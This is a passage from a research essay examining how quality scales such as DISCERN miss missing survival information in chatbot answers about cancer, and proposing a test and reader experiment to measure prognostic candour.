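| DISCERN 15, shared decisions | 2 | 2 |
| The other eight DISCERN items together | 11 | 11 |
| **DISCERN total out of 70** | **33** | **35** |
| Accuracy (1 to 5) | 5 | 5 |
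| Empathy (1 to 5) | 4 | 5 |

The warm answer scores higher on DISCERN because of its sentence about untreated cancer, which earns four points. Giving the odds earns only two, through the item on relevance. If the careful answer had also mentioned what happens without treatment, it would lead by 37 to 35. A stricter rater might give the warm answer 1 for relevance, since it never answers the question, and the original totals would then tie at 33. Telling this person that their father may have about a year to live is therefore worth two to four points out of 70, depending on the rater.

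The two answers tie on accuracy, and both would score zero on the JAMA benchmarks. The warm answer scores higher on empathy because it says more about the person's feelings. A kinder version of the careful answer could also score 5, but then the two would tie on empathy as well.

### Accuracy and completeness depend on what the rater looks for

Accuracy ratings usually cover only what a reply states. Zhang and colleagues lowered the accuracy score for an omission only if it made the reply's central conclusion misleading. Under that rule, a rater who thought the warm answer implied a good outlook could mark it down. But the answer reaches no clear conclusion about the outlook, so another rater could give it a 5.

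Raters who score completeness without a list of required facts compare the reply with their own idea of a good answer, and a long reply about chemotherapy, diet and support groups can easily seem complete. Zhang and colleagues wrote a list for each question, but every fact counted equally, so a reply that covered nine facts out of ten scored 90% even if the missing fact was vital.

### How averages hide a grave omission

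Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by separately recording critical omissions, meaning missing information that could affect when someone seeks care, how doctors diagnose them or which treatment they choose. Ten of the 15 questions called for such information.

| Chatbot | Median Global Quality Scale (1 to 5) | Median accuracy (1 to 5) | Median completeness | Median DISCERN (16 to 80) | Replies with a critical omission |
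|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 91.7% | 44 | 0 of 10 |
| Copilot | 4 | 5 | 91.7% | 44 | 0 of 10 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 5 | 100% | 43 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 | 5 | 90.0% | 36 | 1 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4 | 5 | 90.0% | 35 | 5 of 10 |

DeepSeek left out critical information in half of these replies, yet its median scores for overall quality and accuracy matched every other chatbot's. Its median completeness was less than two percentage points below ChatGPT's. Its DISCERN score was the lowest, but only one point below that of Gemini, which had one critical omission. The five chatbots' omission rates differed significantly overall, but ten questions were too few to show which chatbots differed from each other. None of these omissions concerned cancer survival, but an average score would hide a missing survival figure in the same way.

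Combining ratings can also hide a problem that only some raters see. *The Application of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology*, a review, describes a study in which 20 specialists graded ChatGPT's replies to 30 questions about pancreatic cancer. It reports that 80% of the replies were "very good" or "excellent", but only about 60% of the individual ratings were that high, probably because the researchers combined the 20 ratings for each reply. Nearly 5% of the ratings were "poor", and the review doesn't report why. If one or two specialists had marked a reply "poor" because it left out the prognosis, the other ratings could have outweighed theirs.

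### Credit for sending the reader to a doctor

Raters are right to give credit for a referral, which is usually good advice. But the safety rule that Jiang and colleagues used for lung cancer was flawed because it allowed raters to give the same credit whether or not the reply answered the question.

Charnock writes that to meet DISCERN's item on shared decisions, the text itself must raise specific issues to discuss. Questions that readers have because of gaps in the text don't count. "Ask his oncologist how long people in his situation usually live" would therefore deserve more credit than "His oncologist can tell you more", though it still leaves the person without an answer until the next appointment.

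Developers can also raise a score by adding the cautious wording that a scale rewards. In *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2026), five health professionals scored replies to 25 questions for clinical usefulness on a scale of 1 to 5. The top mark required correct facts, a safety warning where one was needed, and advice that fitted the local health system. The panel then wrote a prompt for Gemini 3.1 Pro that prohibited diagnostic statements and required advice to seek care for urgent symptoms. The average score for English replies rose from 3.99 to 4.68.

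An and colleagues wrote the prompt to produce the features that the scale rewards, so they caution that the model had not gained any medical knowledge. The prompt may well have made the replies safer. But a developer could use the same method to raise a chatbot's scores by adding referrals and warnings, even if its replies left out survival.

### Raters can agree and still miss the omission

Raters can agree closely on a scale that doesn't measure what the researchers want to know, though researchers often report high agreement as a sign that their scoring is sound. In the study of rectal prolapse, the raters agreed almost perfectly on the Global Quality Scale (weighted kappa 0.926), but their scores didn't reflect DeepSeek's critical omissions.

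Assessors agree more easily on narrow rules than on broad judgements. In the Hong Kong study, an independent assessor reached the same safety verdict as the panel on 248 of 250 replies (kappa 0.94), but the five panel members agreed poorly on clinical usefulness (intraclass correlation 0.27). Researchers who choose measures for high agreement may therefore drop harder judgements, such as whether a reply was candid.

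A low kappa can be misleading too. None of the 20 eczema brochures that McCool and colleagues studied stated what would happen without treatment, so both raters gave every brochure the lowest mark on that DISCERN item. The reported kappa was 0 because kappa can't measure agreement when the marks never vary. Someone who looked only at the kappa might dismiss the item as unreliable, even though it had revealed the same omission in every brochure.

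In DISCERN's original tests, agreement on the overall rating (kappa) was 0.53 among the expert panel, 0.40 among people who provide health information, and 0.23 among members of self-help groups, the raters most like patients. Agreement was higher among people with experience of the instrument, so training would probably make ratings more consistent. But it wouldn't change the items, none of which requires an answer to state the odds.

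### When a single figure would be wrong

There is a good case for not requiring a survival figure, because many questions lack the details that determine it. Ying and colleagues used unedited searches such as "fibrous dysplasia skull", and point out that the right answer depends on where the disease is, how far it extends and what symptoms it causes. The same is true of cancer. Someone who types "pancreatic cancer survival" may have a small tumour that a surgeon can remove or a cancer that has already spread to the liver. The overall five-year survival rate of about 13% is too low for the first and too high for the second. Tumour type also matters, since pancreatic neuroendocrine tumours, which are less common, usually have a better outlook.

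If raters demanded one figure in such cases, a chatbot could earn marks by guessing. A figure that was too bleak might lead someone to refuse a useful treatment, while one that was too hopeful might lead them to put off decisions until they were too ill to make them. Stockler and colleagues warned that even the right median can mislead a reader who takes it for a deadline. The Hong Kong panel similarly classed some overly definite interpretations as unsafe, including reassurance about changing results on the PSA test for prostate cancer.

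However, a chatbot can give the outlook without false precision. The examples below are invented replies to someone who mentions pancreatic cancer but not its stage.

| Approach | Invented reply |
|---|---|
| Give a range | Some people live only a few months, and others live for many years. The biggest difference is whether the cancer has spread. Across all stages, about 13 in 100 people are alive five years after diagnosis. |
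| Give a conditional answer | If the cancer has spread to other organs, people live for about a year on average. If surgeons can remove all of it, people usually live longer, but it often comes back. |
| Ask for the missing detail | Do you know whether the cancer has spread? The outlook depends heavily on that, and I can give you a better idea if you tell me. |

None of these replies states how long a particular person will live. Asking whether the cancer has spread gives no odds, so raters who saw only the first reply would have to give credit for the question. A chatbot could also give the conditional answer and then ask, so someone who never wrote back would still learn something.

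The DISCERN handbook supports this approach. One of its model texts for item 8 explains that readers may be able to find out a treatment's overall success rate, even though doctors may not be able to tell each reader whether it will work for them. The text mentions the uncertainty about one person in addition to the success rate for the group. But a reply can earn the same credit on this item by expressing only the uncertainty.

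The person asking named the cancer and wrote that it had spread to the liver. That is enough for a chatbot to explain that doctors can rarely cure this cancer and that people live for about a year on average. The father's age, fitness and treatment would narrow the range, but not having them is a poor excuse for the warm answer.

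## How could a study measure candour and its effect on patients?

Researchers already have tools for scoring how openly a doctor explains a prognosis and for checking whether the patient understood it. They could adapt these tools to study chatbots.

### How raters score clinicians

Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Standardized Patient Improves Human Conversations in Advanced Cancer Care*, tested a training program in which an AI-driven avatar, SOPHIE, plays a woman with incurable lung cancer. The AI is the patient here, and a human has to break the news. The 51 participants, who were health professionals and students, each talked to an actor playing a patient with advanced cancer before and after the training. (About half trained by reading a paper instead.) The actor and four other raters scored each conversation on 18 statements, including these:

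| Skill | What the clinician had to do |
|---|---|
| Asking permission | Ask whether they may share information about the prognosis |
| Finding out how much to tell | Ask how much the patient wants to know about it |
| Checking understanding | Ask the patient to explain the prognosis in their own words |
| Accuracy | Share the prognosis accurately, which in these cases meant less than a year |
| Plain words | Share the prognosis without euphemism or jargon |
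| Empathy | Use empathetic language and validate the patient's emotions |

Most statements were worth up to 5 points and three overall impressions up to 10, for a maximum of 105. Sharing the prognosis accurately was worth only 5 points, so a study of candour would have to report that item separately, as with the PanCanBench checklists. The four outside raters agreed closely on the total score (intraclass correlation 0.882), but they may have agreed less on single items.

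### Five codes for an oncologist's reply

In *Actual and Missed Opportunities for End-of-Life Care Discussions With Oncology Patients*, Knutzen, Sacks and colleagues (2021) studied recordings of 423 visits by people with stage IV cancer to oncologists at two US medical centres. They sorted the oncologists' responses to patients and relatives into five categories.

| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
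| Present | An adequate or complete response | The oncologist explains that chemotherapy may slow the disease but "isn't curing" it, and that the patient must decide whether it is worth the price |
| Partial | An incomplete or inadequate response | A patient asks whether radiation will probably be necessary, and the oncologist replies "Mm-hmm" |
| Avoidant | A change of subject | The oncologist says that tough diseases are never easy, then "let me check on you" |
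| Absent | No direct response | A relative hopes for good news today, and the oncologist says "Okay" |
| Denial | A contradiction of what the patient said | A patient says people assume that stage 4 means dying, and the oncologist replies that many people live for years with it |

The last reply is true of some stage IV cancers, but the oncologist used it to dismiss a remark about dying. Knutzen and colleagues also coded for "optimistic future talk", which means describing the best possible outcome without setting realistic expectations. In their example, an oncologist mentions having had patients on a drug for as long as four and a half years.

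Using these codes, the researchers found at least one missed opportunity to discuss the end of life in 35 (38%) of 93 randomly sampled visits. No equivalent figure exists for chatbots. The researchers settled disagreements about codes by discussion, so a chatbot study would first have to check that independent coders agree.

### What the patient thinks the doctor believes

A patient can misunderstand a candid reply. Ali, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Novel Computational Linguistic Measures, Dialogue System and the Development of SOPHIE*, used a measure of such misunderstanding from 382 visits by people with stage 3 or 4 cancer. The oncologist estimated the patient's chance of living for two years or more, and the patient gave the estimate they believed their doctor would give. Both chose from 100%, about 90%, 75%, 50%, 25%, 10% and 0%, and answers more than one step apart counted as a misunderstanding.

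Patients had to report their doctor's view rather than their own, because a patient can understand a prognosis and still reject it. *Determinants of Patient-Oncologist Prognostic Discordance in Advanced Cancer* makes the same distinction, and treats disagreement that the patient is unaware of as a possible sign of poor communication. According to The ASCO Post, the vast majority of patients in that study did not know that their doctors' opinions about how long they might live differed from their own.

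The measure has two weaknesses for a study of false hope. It ignores direction, so a patient who is far too hopeful counts the same as one who is far too gloomy. It also treats errors of the same size differently. A patient who answers 75% when the doctor said 50% counts as having understood, but one who answers 100% when the doctor said 75% does not, although both are 25 points too high.

Surveys also can't show whether the doctor explained the prognosis badly or not at all. In *First impressions*, a study of 184 patients after their first visit to an oncologist, 65 understood their prognosis differently from their doctor. Of these, 22 said they had not discussed it, although their doctors reported that they had. A chatbot's replies are written, so researchers can check whether it left out the odds or the reader missed them.

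### A test for chatbots

The test proposed here combines these tools and methods from earlier studies. Apparently nobody has run one like it.

Researchers would start with perhaps 24 cases, each with a known type and stage of cancer and published survival figures. Half should have a good outlook, because if every case were bleak, a chatbot that always predicted the worst would appear candid. A few extra cases could leave out the stage, to check whether the chatbot asks for it or explains how the outlook depends on it.

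Each case would have three prompts, and specialists would fix the required facts for each one before seeing any replies. For stage IV pancreatic cancer, where average survival is about a year, they might look like this:

| Prompt | Invented question | Required facts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | How long do people with this usually live? | Average survival is about a year. Some people die within a few months, and a few live for several years. |
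| Indirect | Should we take our big family trip this summer or next? | Waiting is risky, because many people with this diagnosis are very ill or have died within a year. |
| Declines numbers | I don't want any figures, but will the treatment cure me? | Doctors can rarely cure this cancer once it has spread. The reply should give no survival figure. |

A good answer to the indirect question does not need to include a number. Knutzen and colleagues quote an oncologist who told a patient planning a weekend trip to Las Vegas, "I would take it sooner", and explained that the patient would probably start to feel worse within the next few months as their liver failed.

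Graders would give four separate scores and never add them together:

- **Disclosure:** one of the five codes for each required fact.
- **Direction of error:** too hopeful, about right, too bleak or impossible to tell.
- **Clarity:** 1 to 5 for plain words without euphemism or jargon, as in the SOPHIE study.
- **Empathy:** 1 to 5, from different raters, because people tend to let one general impression colour all their ratings.

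Researchers would run each prompt ten times, each time in a fresh conversation. If a chatbot leaves out the odds in 20% of its replies to a question, a single run has a 20% chance of revealing this, while ten runs have an 89% chance of revealing it at least once (1 − 0.8^10). Each chatbot would need 720 conversations (24 × 3 × 10). Researchers would still have to treat the 24 cases as the sample, because ten replies to one question are not independent evidence.

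Finally, each conversation would continue with scripted follow-ups. If the chatbot asked whether the person wanted figures, the scripted reply would follow what the prompt implies, so chatbots would not lose marks for checking first. If the chatbot answered a direct question without giving odds, the next message would repeat the question more plainly. A last message, "So the treatment could still cure me?", could test whether the chatbot gives false hope. Graders would score both the first reply and the whole conversation to distinguish chatbots that need a second request from those that never answer.

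### Do readers come away with the right odds?

The scores so far describe only the text. To measure its effect, researchers could show each reply to a separate, randomly chosen group of readers and ask them the same question before and after reading: "Of 100 people in this situation, how many will be alive in two years?" The signed error is the reader's estimate minus the published figure. After reading, a positive error means false hope and a negative one means undue despair.

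This example uses the same case as the worked example in the first section, where median survival is 12 months. If survival follows an exponential curve, 25 of 100 people are alive after two years. The replies are four of the five invented ones from that section, and the readers' estimates are also invented.

| Reply | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | Change | Signed error after |
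|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 50 | 27 | −23 | +2 |
| Bluntly incomplete | 50 | 10 | −40 | −15 |
| Hopefully distorted | 50 | 60 | +10 | +35 |
| Non-answer | 50 | 50 | 0 | +25 |

The distorted reply and the non-answer both left readers too hopeful, but the distorted reply increased their hope, while the non-answer only failed to correct it. The blunt reply gave a correct median of 12 months, but its readers took that as an upper limit and went from too hopeful to too pessimistic.

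The seven-step scale would not have detected any of this. The average answers after reading are closest to its 25%, 10%, 50% and 50% steps. All are within one step of the correct 25%, so none would count as a misunderstanding.

Averages can mislead here too. If the correct figure were 25% and five readers of one reply estimated 5%, 10%, 25%, 40% and 45%, their average signed error would be zero, although only one of them was right. Researchers should therefore also report the shares of readers who were more than, say, 10 percentage points too high or too low, which in this example are 40% each.

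Researchers could ask two more questions to help explain an error. Asking readers what the reply said about survival, as in the concordance measure, would show whether they missed the odds or read them and disagreed. Asking patients what they hope for themselves would distinguish honest hope from false hope.

Calling any of this an error is open to objection. D'Mello, Wong and colleagues, in *Abstracts of the 39th Annual CAPO Conference* (2024), prefer the term "prognostic beliefs" to "prognostic awareness", because "awareness" implies that the truth about survival can be known. The objection is fair for one person's future, which nobody knows, but much weaker for a question about 100 similar people, which published figures can answer.

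### What current methods leave untested

Better reporting alone would not fill these gaps. CHART, the checklist in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, has 12 items and 39 subitems. Under it, researchers should state the model's version, the dates of their questions and whether each prompt had its own session. They should also publish every reply, define the reference standard and report any check for misleading replies. Another subitem covers how replies differed from the reference standard, and researchers could use it to report whether errors were too hopeful or too bleak.

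But CHART is a guide to reporting, not a way to judge a study's quality, and a study can follow it without measuring candour. Jiang and colleagues followed it in their lung cancer study, and they state that their findings are not evidence of patient outcomes because they enrolled no patients and simulated no consultations. CHART also does not cover randomised trials, so the reader experiment would need to follow the reporting rules for trials too.

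Longer conversations have also been little studied. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (Jeong, Cha and Suh, 2026) searched eight databases and found only eight studies of chatbots built for longer conversations with adults affected by cancer. None of the eight evaluated the conversation itself, such as whether the chatbot kept track of what the person had already said. Only one measured psychological effects with validated questionnaires. A chatbot that gives the odds in its first reply but softens them after a frightened follow-up message would seem candid in a single-turn test, and these eight studies would not have detected the change either.

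The best evidence that researchers need to test chatbot answers on real readers comes from outside cancer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked them to name possible conditions and decide where to seek care. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

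| Who identified a relevant condition | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full scenario | 94.9% on average |
| Chatbots at some point in conversations with participants | 66% to 73% |
| Participants using those chatbots, in their final answers | Below 34.5% |

The control group did better than the participants who used chatbots. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants also often left the chatbot's correct suggestions out of their final answers.

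The same could happen with questions about survival. A patient may not mention the stage of their cancer, or may read a long reply and miss the sentence with the odds. But a single survival figure may be easier to remember than a list of possible conditions, so the loss could be smaller.

Researchers can't avoid the problem by having a language model play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated users did better than real people, and their success at identifying conditions in a given scenario did not predict real people's success. The scripted follow-ups in the proposed test have the same limitation. They allow a fair comparison between chatbots but can't show what frightened people would type.

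### Chatbots change faster than studies appear

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, after companies had released several newer generations of models. Five of the eight studies that Jeong and colleagues found used ChatGPT 4.0. Patients can't use results like these to judge whether to trust current chatbots.

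McKinney and colleagues suggest testing a locked version of a model, which the company does not update. This makes a study easier to repeat, but patients use public websites, where the model can change without notice. A better solution is to make the test easy to rerun. Researchers could publish the prompts and required facts and repeat the test whenever a major new model is released. They should keep some cases private, because published ones can end up in a model's training data.

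The reader experiment's results should stay valid for longer, because readers respond to the wording of an answer, whichever model wrote it. If a study showed that people take "many people now live for years" to mean that most people do, that finding would still apply to later models that used the phrase.

### The cost of grading

If two people each spent five minutes grading each of 720 conversations, they would need 120 hours in total for one chatbot. A model could do most of the grading. McKinney and colleagues recommend using the same grader throughout, choosing one from a different family than the models being tested, and having people check a sample of its scores.

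That check matters especially for candour. SOPHIE's software labels what trainees say as empathetic, explicit or empowering. In a published sample, a trainee tells the patient "you have only a few months left I am afraid". This is explicit, but the software labelled it as empathetic, perhaps because of the words "I am afraid".

Recruiting readers is cheaper. If individual estimates typically vary by about 25 points, roughly 100 readers per reply would usually be enough to detect a 10-point difference between two replies. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25. At that rate, the 400 readers in the worked example would cost £900 before fees. Testing replies from many cases would take more readers, and recruiting people with cancer would cost more.

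### Could taking part cause harm?

Reading about early death can upset people, and a study should not give patients misleading information about their own illness. Researchers could therefore start with adults who do not have cancer and use invented cases. Bean and colleagues similarly used written scenarios to limit the risk to participants, but they acknowledge that people given an invented illness do not feel the stress of a real one.

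*The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care*, a systematic review, describes a Japanese experiment with 105 women who had undergone curative surgery for breast cancer. They watched filmed consultations in which a doctor either gave figures, such as a two-year survival rate, or did not. The women knew what it is like to have cancer, but the bad news was not about them. A study could use written chatbot replies in the same way, and give everyone the correct figures at the end.

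Researchers should also measure distress, but not treat it as proof that a reply was bad. Many patients in the trial by Nahm and colleagues found the three scenarios both upsetting and helpful. Reactions also vary between groups. In another study in the systematic review, women were more likely than men to find the worst-case scenario upsetting, and patients aged 50 or under were more likely to do so than those aged 70 or over.

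### Not everyone wants to know

In *Anticancer Treatment Goals and Prognostic Misperceptions among Advanced Cancer Outpatients*, 87.6% of the patients wanted their oncologist to tell them their prognosis, but only 35.2% said that they had received this information at that day's appointment. About one in eight did not want to know. The proportion who want to know may differ between countries, and some families expect the doctor to speak to them before the patient. A test that rewarded survival figures in every reply would ignore these differences.

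The proposed test avoids this by scoring each reply against the wish stated in the prompt. A chatbot fails if it gives figures to someone who has declined them or withholds them from someone who has asked. Running the same cases in several languages would show whether a chatbot treats speakers of some languages as preferring not to know, even when they say they want to know.

Researchers would need to check survival figures and wording locally. Knutzen and colleagues note that older African American patients often take "end of life" to mean the time after death, so a reply that seems clear to one reader may mislead another. Researchers should also be careful about attributing differences to culture. The ASCO Post reports that nonwhite patients were much more likely than white patients to have different expectations from their doctors, but this could be because doctors explained less to them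 rather than because they wanted to know less.
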